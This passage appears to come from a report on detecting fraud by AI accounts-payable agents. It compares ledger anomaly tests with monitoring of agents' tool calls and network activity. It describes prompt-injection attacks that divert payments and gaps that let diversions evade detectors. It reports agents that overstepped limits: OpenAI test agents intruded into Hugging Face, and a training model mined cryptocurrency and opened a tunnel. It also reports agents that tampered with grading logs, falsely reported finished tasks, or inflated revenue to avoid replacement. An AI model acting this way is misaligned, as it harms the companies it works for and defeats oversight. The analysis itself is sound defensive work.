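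The 84 percent figure probably exaggerates the loss. Examiners reported the signs after they had identified the perpetrator, and honest employees can also be close to suppliers or reluctant to take time off. The figure also does not show how often a warning sign led someone to report the fraud.

Suppliers and customers can still report a problem. In ACFE's study, customers provided 21 percent of the tips and vendors 11 percent. Together, their tips accounted for as much as 14 percent of all first detections, more than automated monitoring and reconciliation combined. The pump supplier has a strong reason to complain if its $48,200 does not arrive.

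This is a reason to give outsiders a formal reporting channel. In ACFE's cases, organizations with such channels had a median loss of $100,000 and a median duration of 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without. Other differences between the organizations may explain part of the gap, as with ACFE's figures for data monitoring, and the cases are not evidence of how well the channels work for agents.

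A reporting channel also has to bypass the agent. If the accounts-payable agent reads all supplier emails, a complaint about a missing payment could reach the agent that diverted it, and the agent might reply that the money is on its way. If the agent pays an invoice from a fictitious supplier, no honest outsider is missing money, so none has a reason to complain.

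## The case for watching the agent's steps instead of its transactions

Many security researchers would instead monitor the agent's steps: which tools it uses, what data it reads and which network connections it opens. Security teams already look for intruders in computer networks this way. The researchers argue that by the time the pump payment reaches the ledger, most of the useful evidence is missing, including the email the agent read beforehand and any supplier record it edited.

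A tool call is a single request from an agent to a piece of software, such as a purchase-order lookup. For an ordinary invoice, the factory's agent might read the invoice, look up the order and the goods receipt, post the journal entry and start the payment. If a hidden instruction leads it to also edit the supplier's bank details, its list of tool calls has an extra item.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the search for such departures execution anomaly detection. Some of the methods it covers judge a whole run, while others flag individual calls. *TrajAD* (2026) criticizes earlier checks for looking only at an agent's final output or at isolated calls. Its method checks the run repeatedly as it unfolds and tries to locate the faulty step.

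### How TraceAegis learns what is normal

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) test a detector on two simulated agents. One directs patients to hospital departments. The other handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer, so it is fairly similar to the factory's agent. This simulated purchasing agent looks up which division buys the item, whether the budget counts as small or large, and which purchasing method applies. Then it submits the request through the matching tool.

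The data come from a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records every call. TraceAegis uses each call's inputs, the tool's reply and the order of the calls. It doesn't need the agent's instructions or internal reasoning. The researchers collected 1,300 normal runs for each agent, and the purchasing agent's runs averaged nine calls.

TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels, according to where they appear in normal runs. The tool that looks up the division goes near the top because the later calls depend on its result. Tools that can run in either order share a level. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety, for example, might get the orthopedics checklist before or after the psychiatry one.

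The program then splits each run into short units that move down through the levels. The patient's run becomes one unit that ends in orthopedics and another that ends in psychiatry. This way the detector doesn't need an example of every combination of departments.

Next, a language model turns each unit into a rule consisting of an action and the conditions that led to it. If one run sent a patient with knee pain to orthopedics and another sent a patient with arm pain there, the merged rule accepts either symptom.

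To check a new run, TraceAegis splits it in the same way and flags it if any unit contains a sequence of calls that never appeared in the normal data. If the sequence is familiar, a language model checks whether the details of the calls satisfy the rule, and the run is flagged if they don't. Removing the levels from one version of the hospital detector reduced its precision from 93 to 44 percent.

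### What it caught and what it flagged by mistake

Liu and colleagues created 300 abnormal runs for the purchasing agent. Half contained a new sequence of calls, caused by an illegitimate request or a malicious reply from a tool. The other half followed a familiar sequence but had the wrong content. In one of these runs, the agent sent a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division.

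| Language model inside TraceAegis | New sequences caught | Wrong content caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 150 of 150 | 129 of 150 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 150 of 150 | 109 of 150 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 150 of 150 | 64 of 150 | 22% |

The researchers do not report false-positive rates, so those in the last column are calculated from their precision and recall, assuming the test included 300 normal runs. That number also fits their accuracy figures. At a 6 percent rate, a company with 100,000 payments a month would have about 6,000 false positives to review, assuming one run per payment. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

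The perfect score on new sequences is less reassuring than it looks. If an agent sometimes updates bank details for legitimate reasons, its normal data will include that sequence. A fraudulent update could then follow the same steps with a different account number, and the detector would have to identify the fraud from the content.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, where an authorized team attacked an agent that searches software for security flaws. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 runs (94 percent) in which the team had altered the sequence of steps. The researchers give no count of false positives for that trial.

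As with any baseline, the normal data used by TraceAegis may already contain subverted runs. New data can add relationships between tools to the model but cannot remove any it has already learned, so someone would have to rebuild the model from clean data to correct it.

### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

A detector might score well by recognizing the tasks it trained on instead of the attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested for this on recorded sessions from agents that managed calendars, files, databases and web searches. It measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5.

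For each call, Zavrak first gave a detector only the tool's name, the length of its reply and a numerical fingerprint of the inputs. The detector scored 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but only 0.64 on new tasks. Adding the text of the inputs and replies helped far more than changing the type of model. The best version reached 0.975 on new tasks, with 93 percent recall and a 7 percent false-positive rate. On a second dataset, which had shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same method caught 64 percent of attacks and flagged 27 percent of normal sessions.

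A detector that caught 87 percent of attacks on both inputs and replies caught just 37 percent of those that changed only a tool's inputs, such as a file path. The second figure is rough because there were only 57 such sessions. It is still the most important result for payments, because replacing one bank account number with another is the same kind of small change.

Even the better scores may overstate how well the detector works. All the attacked sessions in Zavrak's main dataset came from one language model, while the normal ones came from eight, so the detector may have relied partly on that model's writing style. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) notes a similar problem with an earlier detector, Praetor, whose evaluation took normal runs from one benchmark and attacks from another.

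Other tools, which scan what an agent reads for injected instructions, can also behave differently on agents. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that one of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2 percent of harmless emails, but 30 percent of harmless tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 67 percent in another. Some competing detectors flagged almost none, so a company would need to test any such product on its own agent's data.

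A more promising approach is to plant decoys that a compromised agent might use. *AgentShield* (2026) adds fake tools and fake credentials that no legitimate task requires, along with lists of permitted inputs. At the factory, a decoy might be a tool that appears to export every supplier's bank details. On commercial models, AgentShield caught between 91 and 100 percent of the attacks that succeeded. It raised no false alarms in 485 normal-use tests on one of those models, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.8 percent. The decoys would not expose an agent that misuses only its real payment tool, so detecting that misuse depends on whether the permitted inputs include a correct list of supplier accounts.

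### What first revealed two real cases

Benchmarks contain attacks that researchers designed. Two incidents show how people noticed agents that misbehaved without anyone planning it.

The first involved ROME, a model that Alibaba researchers were training to carry out programming tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the first sign of trouble came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from the team's training metrics. Early one morning, the firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. After the violations recurred, the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with the agent's tool calls. They also found that the agent had opened an outbound tunnel, a connection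 that could give an outside computer access. The paper does not report how long after the first violation the team found the cause.

In the second incident, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the break-in when its anomaly-detection system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, connected several signals that together pointed to an intrusion. OpenAI's technical report dates the first confirmed exposure of Hugging Face's production secrets to early on July 11. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last recorded action came about 58 hours later, after Hugging Face's security team had cut their network access. Much of that time fell on a weekend,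 and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI had earlier warnings on its own side:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security tool detected a port sweep, which is a systematic search for ways into a network. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
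- **July 5:** An alert followed the failure of an internal software server. Responders found unauthorized administrator access and took the server offline, and the evaluations resumed two days later.
- **July 19:** A security tool flagged unusual requests involving accounts and access rights. Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

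The agents had regained internet access on July 8, more than 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Detection was only part of the problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen an agent use it weeks before.

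These cases support monitoring network connections and access rights more than they support detectors such as TraceAegis. A learned model of normal tool calls did not raise the first alarm in either incident, though neither company reports having one in place. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company had improved the monitor's recall for this kind of behavior during its investigation.

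An accounts-payable agent would also produce fewer signs of subversion that network monitoring could detect. The agents in both incidents could run code and connect to unfamiliar computers. A diverted payment for pumps could go through the company's usual bank connection, under the agent's own login, without triggering a firewall.

### The auditors' reply

Auditors can object that a step log is a poor substitute for a ledger, first because of its size. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failures and was impractical to reconstruct by hand.

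The company used AI agents for the analysis and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it switched to a model running on its own computers. An audit department that plans to investigate agents this way would need such a model ready beforehand.

Logs also vary between runs, even when the agent does nothing wrong. TraceAegis needs its levels and units because an agent can properly complete a task in several ways. A bank reconciliation doesn't have this problem because the amount that left the account is the same whichever document the agent opened first.

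Judging the log may be the hardest part. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that reported finishing a task when they had not. Advani checked their reports against the state of the system they had worked on, as an auditor might check a bank statement. Language models that read the agents' logs did little better than chance at spotting the false reports, partly because they treated confident closing statements as evidence of success. Their best AUROC was 0.65 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another.

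This is good evidence against asking a language model to judge the log, but not against keeping the log. Simple statistical detectors based on word frequencies scored 0.83 and 0.95 on the same two benchmarks, so the logs did contain useful signals. Advani recommends tuning such detectors to each type of work and using them to choose which cases to examine. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a small model that checks sequences of agent steps, takes 32 milliseconds per check, while a language-model judge takes more than half a second.

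The ledger's advantage is that it records the harm itself when the harm is a payment, but it wouldn't show that an agent had copied the supplier list to an outsider. The table lists what each source could show if the company keeps a complete log and an independent list of confirmed supplier accounts.

| What the agent did | Ledger and bank records | Tool-call log | Network and access alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
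| Followed a hidden instruction to change bank details | Payment to an unconfirmed account | The invoice text and an unusual edit | Nothing, if the agent had editing rights |
| Acted on a false email about a bank change | Payment to an unconfirmed account | The email, then a possibly normal sequence | Nothing |
| Invented a telephone confirmation | Payment to an unconfirmed account | A confirmation with no call before it | Nothing |
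| Sent supplier data to an outsider | Nothing | The data it read and sent | A connection to an unfamiliar address |
| Used company computers for unrelated work | A higher computing bill, later | Commands unrelated to the task | Unusual traffic |

The log is useful only if the agent cannot rewrite it. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to deceive the software that graded them. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. A company can get similar protection by recording calls at a gateway, as TraceAegis does, and denying the agent access to the recordings.

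If an identifier like the lender's case number linked each payment to its tool calls, an auditor could trace a payment to an unconfirmed account back to the email that prompted it. The auditor could also start with a suspicious email and find every payment the agent made after reading it.

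## Whether a subverted agent's transactions look unusual

An auditor who has the ledger but no log of the agent's steps has to rely on how the payments look, and each kind of anomaly test has its own definition of "unusual". A payment that ranks among the most unusual on one test may score as ordinary on another.

### Scoring one diverted payment by hand

Suppose the agent sends the $48,200 for the pumps to a bank account the company has never paid. The payment is otherwise normal. The agent starts it at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, 30 days after the invoice. The month's other 99,999 payments are made up, so the scores only illustrate the methods.

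The simplest tests are fixed rules. A company might flag entries that exceed $100,000, are posted at night or on a weekend, or are posted more than ten days after the document date. The pump payment breaks none of these rules. A rule that flags the first payment to any new bank account would catch it, but someone has to think of that rule beforehand.

*Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) tested a set of rules on 30 synthetic sets of Brazilian company books. Each set contained one defect that a program could detect, such as an unbalanced entry, and one that required judgment, such as a personal expense booked as a business cost. The rules found 28 of the 30 program-detectable defects but none of the 30 that required judgment, because no rule covered those. In a later experiment, a stronger set of rules missed all 15 defects of one type because the delivery stamps spelled out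 the month. A rule written for that format detects them.

Digit tests look at a whole collection of amounts. According to Benford's law, the share of amounts that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d) in many naturally occurring collections. About 30 percent begin with 1, 9.7 percent with 4 and 4.6 percent with 9. An agent that invented thousands of invoices just below a $5,000 approval limit would produce too many 4s, but the test would miss a few false invoices. Among 100,000 payments, the law predicts about 9,691 that begin with 4, and chance typically moves that count by about 94, far more than 20 false invoices would. Diverting the pump payment does not change its amount, so it has no effect on the digits.

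A nearest-neighbor test measures how far a payment lies from the payments most like it. The software first turns each payment into numbers. It might express the amount and the payment delay in standard deviations, and one-hot encode the bank account, which means giving each account its own column that contains 1 if the payment went to that account and 0 if it didn't. The distance between two payments x and y is √(Σ(xⱼ − yⱼ)²), where j runs over the columns. A payment's score is its distance to, say, the fifth-nearest other payment.

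If the pump money goes to its usual account, the fifth-nearest payment might differ by 0.3 standard deviations in amount and 0.4 in delay, giving a score of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If the money goes to the new account, the payment differs from every other payment by 1 in each of two account columns, so it scores at least √(1 + 1), or about 1.4. That is nearly three times as high, but an honest payment would rank above it, with a score of at least 3, if its amount were at least three standard deviations from that of every other payment.

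An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a payment from the rest. The program takes a random sample of payments, cuts it at a random point in a random column, and keeps cutting the resulting groups the same way until each payment is alone. These cuts form a tree, and the program builds many trees. A payment's score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of cuts it needs across the trees and c is the average expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 payments. With a sample of 256, a payment that is alone after three cuts on average scores 0.82, and one that needs the expected number scores 0.5.

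The new bank account barely affects this score. Each of the 200 trees is built from a sample of 256 payments, and there is only about a 40 percent chance that any of those samples includes the pump payment. In a tree whose sample leaves it out, the new account's column contains only zeros, so the tree can't split on that column.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. After training on the ledger, it rebuilds common combinations well and rare ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error, Σ(xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², where xⱼ is the true value in column j and x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value. For an ordinary pump payment, the network might be off by 0.1 on the amount, 0.2 on the delay and 0.1 on the usual account, for a total of 0.06. For the diverted payment, it might rebuild the usual account's column as 0.9 when the true value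 is 0, and the new account's column as 0 when the true value is 1. If the errors on the amount and delay stay the same, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.81 + 1.00 = 1.86, which is 31 times as high.

### Five ledgers and nine detectors

International auditing standards require external auditors to test journal entries, but a team can examine only a few of them in detail. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) therefore compares detectors by the entries they list for an auditor who can review only a limited number.

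They used four real ledgers from clients of DATEV, a German accounting software company. Each covers one client's fiscal year, and they contain 3,461, 5,080, 17,505 and 279,975 postings. Every posting lists an account and a contra account, which is the account on the other side of the entry. The other fields include the amount, the user and the payment period. The researchers altered individual postings to create five types of anomaly:

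- an extreme amount
- an extreme payment period
- an account that appears nowhere else in the ledger
- a contra account that appears nowhere else
- a pair of accounts that never otherwise occur together

In the study's main experiment, 1.5 percent of the postings were altered, which is 52 in the smallest ledger and 4,200 in the largest. The study also used a public, synthetic ledger of a fictional company that trades in garden tools. It contains 102,429 journal entries, including 850 anomalies of eight types.

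The nine detectors included a nearest-neighbor test, an isolation forest, an autoencoder, a variational (probabilistic) autoencoder and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA summarizes the columns with a few linear combinations and scores how badly a posting fits the pattern. The researchers fixed every setting in advance and did not label the altered postings for the detectors. They trained each detector on the same ledger it then scored, anomalies included.

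### 98 hits, nearly all of one type

Precision at 100 is the share of anomalies among the first 100 postings on a list. On the largest ledger, it was 0.98 for PCA and both kinds of autoencoder, but only 0.34 for the nearest-neighbor test.

But on average, at least 95.8 of the 98 hits were postings to a previously unused account, so an auditor who worked through that list would have learned almost nothing about the other four types.

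Per-type recall, the share of each type's anomalies that appear in the first k items, shows this. It is harder to interpret on large ledgers, because a list of 100 may be too short to hold every anomaly of a type. The largest ledger contained 336 unused accounts, so the highest possible recall for that type was 100/336, or 0.30. The three detectors' recall was 0.29 for that type and rounded to zero for all the others.

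Gronewald and colleagues introduced fair-share recall to compare whole lists. It divides the review budget equally among the anomaly types. If a type has too few anomalies to fill its share, the remainder goes to the other types. Hits beyond a type's share don't raise the score. With equal weights, the score is the average of min(hits, share)/share over all types.

On the largest ledger, each of the five types has a share of 20. A list with 96 unused accounts and two extreme amounts would score (20/20 + 2/20)/5 = 0.22. The three leading detectors scored at most 0.226, while the nearest-neighbor test scored between 0.284 and 0.344 with about a third as many hits. These figures come from averages over five runs, so a single nearest-neighbor run could score lower. The ranking also depends on weighting all types equally, although it held in nine of the 11 weightings the researchers tried.

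On the smallest ledger, a list of 100 was long enough to include every anomaly. The table shows the share of each anomaly type that three of the detectors placed on that list.

| Type of anomaly | Number injected | Nearest neighbor | Autoencoder | Isolation forest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extreme amount | 22 | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| Extreme payment period | 10 | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| Unused contra account | 4 | 15% | 0% | 5% |
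| Unused account | 4 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Unusual account pair | 12 | 58% | 18% | 0% |

Much of this pattern comes from how the software encodes a field. Each unused account had its own column, as the new bank account did in the hand calculation. PCA also divides each column by its standard deviation. In a ledger of 100,000 payments, a column with a single 1 has such a small standard deviation that the 1 becomes about 316, which puts the payment near the top of the list. The nearest-neighbor test does not enlarge the 1 to a comparable degree, so unusual amounts easily outrank a new account.

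The software gave columns only to the 20 most common contra accounts, so unused ones did not get their own. No detector found more than 15 percent of the anomalies involving unused contra accounts on any of the four ledgers. This could matter a great deal for payments, because the largest ledger has 24 accounts and 12,359 contra accounts, and the contra accounts probably include individual suppliers. If so, a payment to a supplier that the agent had just invented would be the type of anomaly that every detector mostly missed.

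### Anomalies that lie between entries

A list of 1,000 entries covers about 1 percent of the public ledger. The next table gives the best recall any of the nine detectors achieved on such a list for each type. The last column is for a model trained on entries labeled with the correct answers, which a company would rarely have.

| Type of anomaly | Number | Best of nine detectors | Model trained on answers |
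|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High amount | 120 | 47% | 97% |
| High cash disbursement | 60 | 25% | 59% |
| Delayed entry | 120 | 2% | 43% |
| Very delayed entry | 120 | 68% | 96% |
| Entry outside working hours | 100 | 63% | 97% |
| Weekend entry | 250 | 3% | 79% |
| Shadow bank account | 60 | 100% | 98% |
| Cross-linked clearing | 20 | 5% | 0% |

A clearing entry records that a payment has settled an earlier invoice. In a cross-linked clearing, the reference points to an unrelated transaction. For example, the factory's agent might mark the pump invoice as settled by a payment for cleaning services. The amount, date and accounts may all be ordinary. The error is visible only when the entry is compared with the invoice, but the detectors score each line of the ledger separately. The model trained on correct answers had the same limitation and also missed all 20 of these anomalies.

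Gronewald and colleagues then tried a much simpler score, which counted how many of three fields (user, item text and gross amount) differed between each clearing entry and the entry it was recorded as settling. The first 1,000 entries ranked by this score included all 20 cross-linked clearings and 92 percent of the weekend anomalies. The comparison is not fair, because they devised this score after seeing the other results, but it does show that the ledger already contained the evidence.

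Part of that success comes from the way the researchers' software generated the ledger. In the ledger's normal transactions, the same user enters and pays an invoice, so a change of user is suspicious. A real company that segregates duties would expect two different users. If one agent does both jobs under one login, there is no change of user to detect, though a difference in amount would remain.

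No detector was best for every purpose. The nearest-neighbor test found 215 anomalies in the first 1,000 entries on its list, but its first cross-linked clearing was entry 4,641. HBOS, which scores how rare each field's value is, found only 67 anomalies in its first 1,000 entries but had found at least one of every type by entry 1,386. The lists from HBOS and four other detectors began almost entirely with legitimate entries on rarely used accounts, such as wages and rent.

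Combining rules with detectors helped. Of the entries that a rule for weekends and odd hours selected, 2.5 percent were anomalous. When the best detector ranked those entries, 23 percent of the top 100 were anomalous.

### What reviewers' feedback changed

The study tested whether a detector improved when told which of its flagged entries were really bad. A simulated reviewer, who was always right, examined the 25 highest-ranked entries in each of four rounds. After each of the first three rounds, the detector retrained with the reviewer's answers and ranked the remaining entries again.

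On the public ledger, feedback raised the number of anomalies found in 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3, averaged over three runs. The average number of anomaly types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight, and fair-share recall from 0.22 to 0.23. When the researchers retrained the detector without the feedback, it found 40.3 anomalies of 3.3 types. On average, the feedback therefore accounted for the additional anomalies, but not for any increase in the number of types.

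The reviewer can only label entries that the detector already ranks highly, so the detector learns from those labels to find more of the same. In one run, 60 of the 71 anomalies found were shadow bank accounts, which are postings rerouted to a rarely used second bank account. In another, 58 of 64 were high amounts. The reviewer did not see a delayed entry, a weekend anomaly, a high cash disbursement or a cross-linked clearing in any run. Three runs on one synthetic ledger are limited evidence, but the mechanism is general enough that a company should expect it elsewhere.

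This narrowing can be useful after an incident. If the factory discovers one payment that a hidden instruction diverted, feedback would help it find similar payments quickly, but would not help it find an agent that was doing something else.

### Diversions by an agent

A literature search found no published test of anomaly detectors on a ledger kept by a manipulated agent. *A2AS* (2025), a paper on agent security, describes an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account, but only as a hypothetical scenario. Applying the results from human-style ledgers to agents is therefore an inference.

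The closest test involves agents that buy online services. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) generated synthetic payment sessions from statistics on real purchases and inserted 20 types of fraud and misbehavior. They set their transaction checks to flag about 10 percent of clean training sessions. On new data, the checks flagged 6.5 percent of clean sessions, 5 percent of those in which an agent obeyed an injected instruction, and 6 percent of those in which the payment went to a substituted payee, so neither kind of compromised session looked more suspicious than a clean one.

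Checks on the agents' written reasoning flagged 35 percent of the sessions in which an agent obeyed an instruction, which supports the case for watching an agent's steps. The transaction checks did much better on cruder misconduct, catching 90 percent of sessions with payments over the agent's limit and 89 percent of those in which payments gradually increased.

These results are evidence that a diversion does not naturally stand out, but they are weak evidence about a factory. Each type had only about 30 sessions, so the true rates could be noticeably higher. The median payment was $0.007, and the researchers, who work for the company Gordon AI, designed both the attacks and the detectors. A factory that pays the same suppliers every month should have a steadier baseline than an agent that shops for services online.

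Whether a diversion stands out at the factory depends first on which fields the test includes. The four DATEV ledgers don't include suppliers' bank account numbers. If the pump payment had been in one of them, all ten fields would have been the same whether the money went to the supplier or a thief. To detect diversions, a company has to add the receiving account to the data, ideally with a flag for accounts it has never paid before.

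Repeated diversions can make one another look less unusual. If the agent sends six payments of similar size to the same new account, each has five close neighbors, and its nearest-neighbor score may fall to about 0.5. PCA is also less sensitive to an account that receives 20 payments than to one that receives a single payment, because the 1 in that account's column becomes about 71 instead of 316. The shadow bank accounts in the public ledger are a partial parallel, since 60 entries used the same suspicious account. PCA and the autoencoders ranked all 60 in their top 1,000 entries, but only about one in their top 100.

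Some familiar warning signs are also less useful for agents. An entry at 3 a.m. may be suspicious when a clerk posts it, but agents can work all night. At least four of the public ledger's eight types involve an unusual user, and a subverted agent that posts under its normal login would not produce that signal. Detectors may therefore do worse on an agent's ledger than they did in the study.

The proportion of bad entries would also be lower. The researchers altered 1.5 percent of the client postings, whereas 20 diversions among 100,000 payments is 0.02 percent. A list of 100 payments from that month could contain at most 20 diversions.

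### Inflated sales and small overcharges

Some misbehavior would probably stand out. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run competing firms in a simulated coffee market and told two roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 in revenue. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they sold each other the same kind of coffee at inflated prices in all three runs. In one run, each sold the other 30 kilograms at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and booked $30,000 in revenue. Judging by these prices, an extreme-amount test would very likely flag such entries.

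Adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, removed the trades at inflated prices. Monitoring may therefore deter agents to some extent, as it does employees, at least if the prompt mentions it. But the agents could also adapt to a control. When they had a profit target and the simulation began revaluing inventory at the end of the run, two GPT-6 Astra agents traded at the highest price the revaluation accepted.

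A small, consistent bias is much harder to find than a single extreme entry. Suppose a hidden instruction leads the factory's agent to accept a 2 percent overcharge on every invoice. The pumps now cost $49,164 instead of $48,200. Every other amount also rises by 2 percent, so the average and the standard deviation do too, and each payment is exactly as many standard deviations from the average as before.

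The overcharge does not change the scores from any test that learns from that month's data and uses these standardized amounts. The nearest-neighbor distances and the autoencoder's inputs stay the same. The isolation forest's random cuts separate the same payments, and amounts that follow Benford's law still follow it when multiplied by a constant. A fixed limit of $100,000 would catch only the few payments that the extra 2 percent pushed over it.

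If the agent overcharges for only one supplier, the scores change too little to matter. Gronewald and colleagues found that milder anomalies were harder to detect, though all of theirs were fairly extreme. Their hardest setting placed the altered amounts at the ledger's 99.9th percentile, and their easiest at five times that level. On the third-largest client ledger, which had 5,080 postings, with 3 percent of them altered, the nearest-neighbor test's hits fell from 63 per 100 in the easiest setting to 39 in the hardest. A 2 percent overcharge on pumps would be far below the 99.9th percentile.

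The 2 percent increase would show up in a comparison with last year's data, but it would look like an ordinary price rise. Srivastava and Paul found the same problem with much larger overcharges. Their fraudulent sellers charged between 15 and 70 percent more than the quoted price, but about 15 percent of honest purchases also cost at least 15 percent more than the quote. To keep false positives within the budget, the price check had to allow prices up to 45 percent above the quote. The transaction checks as a whole flagged only 3 percent of the overcharged sessions.

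Checking invoices against a price that the agent can't influence would solve much of this problem. The purchase order still lists the pumps at $1,205 each, so an invoice charging $1,229.10 each fails the three-way match even if many other invoices contain the same overcharge. This holds only if the agent can't edit the order or waive the difference.

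## How many false alarms the checks produce

When bad payments are as rare as diversions, a check that seldom makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms.

### One bad payment in 5,000

Suppose the company where 20 of 100,000 monthly payments go to the wrong accounts uses a check with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, meaning it flags 1 percent of legitimate payments. The check catches 18 of the 20 diversions but also flags about 1,000 of the 99,980 legitimate payments, so its precision is 18/1,018, or 1.8 percent.

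In general, precision is rb/(rb + f(1 − b)), where r is the recall, b is the share of payments that are bad and f is the false-positive rate. Better recall barely helps, since catching all 20 diversions would only raise the check's precision to 2 percent. To reach a precision of one half, the check could flag no more than 18 legitimate payments, a false-positive rate of 0.018 percent, which is about 55 times lower than 1 percent.

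If staff have time to review only 150 of the 1,018 flagged payments and choose them at random, they will find two or three diversions on average. That is about 13 percent of all diversions, even though the check flags 90 percent of them.

A narrow rule can come much closer to the required rate than a general anomaly test. Suppose the company flags every payment to an account that the supplier has not confirmed, and 50 suppliers change banks that month. If each of them receives one payment before confirming the new account, the rule flags 50 legitimate payments along with all 20 diversions. Its precision is 29 percent, and staff can check all 70 payments. The figure of 50 is invented, and the rule detects only payments to unconfirmed accounts.

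Another option is to flag only payments that fail two checks. If each check had 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, and their errors were unrelated, about 16 diversions and 10 legitimate payments would fail both. But errors are often related, because a legitimate payment that is large, late and urgent may fail both checks.

### Rules and a detector on 51,076 entries

*Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the comparison of nine detectors, tested such combinations on a synthetic ledger. It contained 51,076 journal entries, of which the researchers had altered 573 to make them anomalous. They began with four standard audit rules, which flag:

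- the 1,000 largest entries
- payments of more than €1,500 from cash accounts
- entries posted ten or more days late
- entries made outside working hours or on weekends

The researchers then combined the rules with an isolation forest in two ways. In one, they gave the forest each entry's rule results as additional data. In the other, they ran the rules and the forest separately and kept only the entries that both flagged.

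| Method | Anomalies found | False positives | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four rules | 573 of 573 | 10,019 | 5% |
| Isolation forest with rule results as data | 573 of 573 | 1,881 | 23% |
| Entries that both rules and forest flagged | 554 of 573 | 1,214 | 31% |

Giving the forest the rule results removed 81 percent of the false positives without losing any anomalies. Requiring both methods to agree removed another 667 false positives but missed 19 anomalies. The rules had flagged every anomaly, so all 19 misses came from the forest.

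The researchers planted anomalies only among entries that the rules already flagged, so the rules were certain to have perfect recall. This also helped the forest that received the rule results, since every anomaly broke at least one rule. The rules would not have flagged the diverted pump payment. The study is therefore good evidence that a detector can shorten a list of rule violations, but it can't show how many anomalies the rules would miss.

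As in the tests on client ledgers, anomalies were far more common than diversions are likely to be. They made up 1.1 percent of all entries. The forest with the rule results flagged 3.7 percent of normal entries. At that rate, it would flag about 3,700 legitimate payments out of 100,000, and even if it caught all 20 diversions, its precision would be about half a percent.

At least one rule had flagged 1,571 of the 1,881 false positives, and 284 of the remaining 310 involved buying or selling one product. An auditor who noticed this could remove many false alarms at once by writing an exception for that product, but a bad entry covered by the exception could then pass without review.

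### Thirty years of too many exceptions

Auditors call an item an "exception" when one of their tests flags it. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* (Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have struggled for 30 years with excessive numbers of exceptions. Some organizations respond by turning off whole groups of rules, and others go back to checking samples.

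One field case involved duplicate payments at a US county. The county's tests produced 6,980 exceptions, of which only seven were real errors. Rozario and Issa (2020) ranked the exceptions using weights that experts had assigned to different warning signs. Reviewing the top 800 would have found four of the seven errors, about five times the average for 800 exceptions chosen at random. Even so, 199 of every 200 exceptions reviewed would have been false alarms.

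*Exception prioritization in the continuous auditing environment* (Li, Chan and Kogan, 2016) proposes ranking exceptions by a suspicion score. Each score is based on the rules the exception breaks, and the scores change as auditors report which exceptions were real. Svanberg and colleagues object that each organization has to develop its own rules and scores, and that the results become harder to interpret as the system learns.

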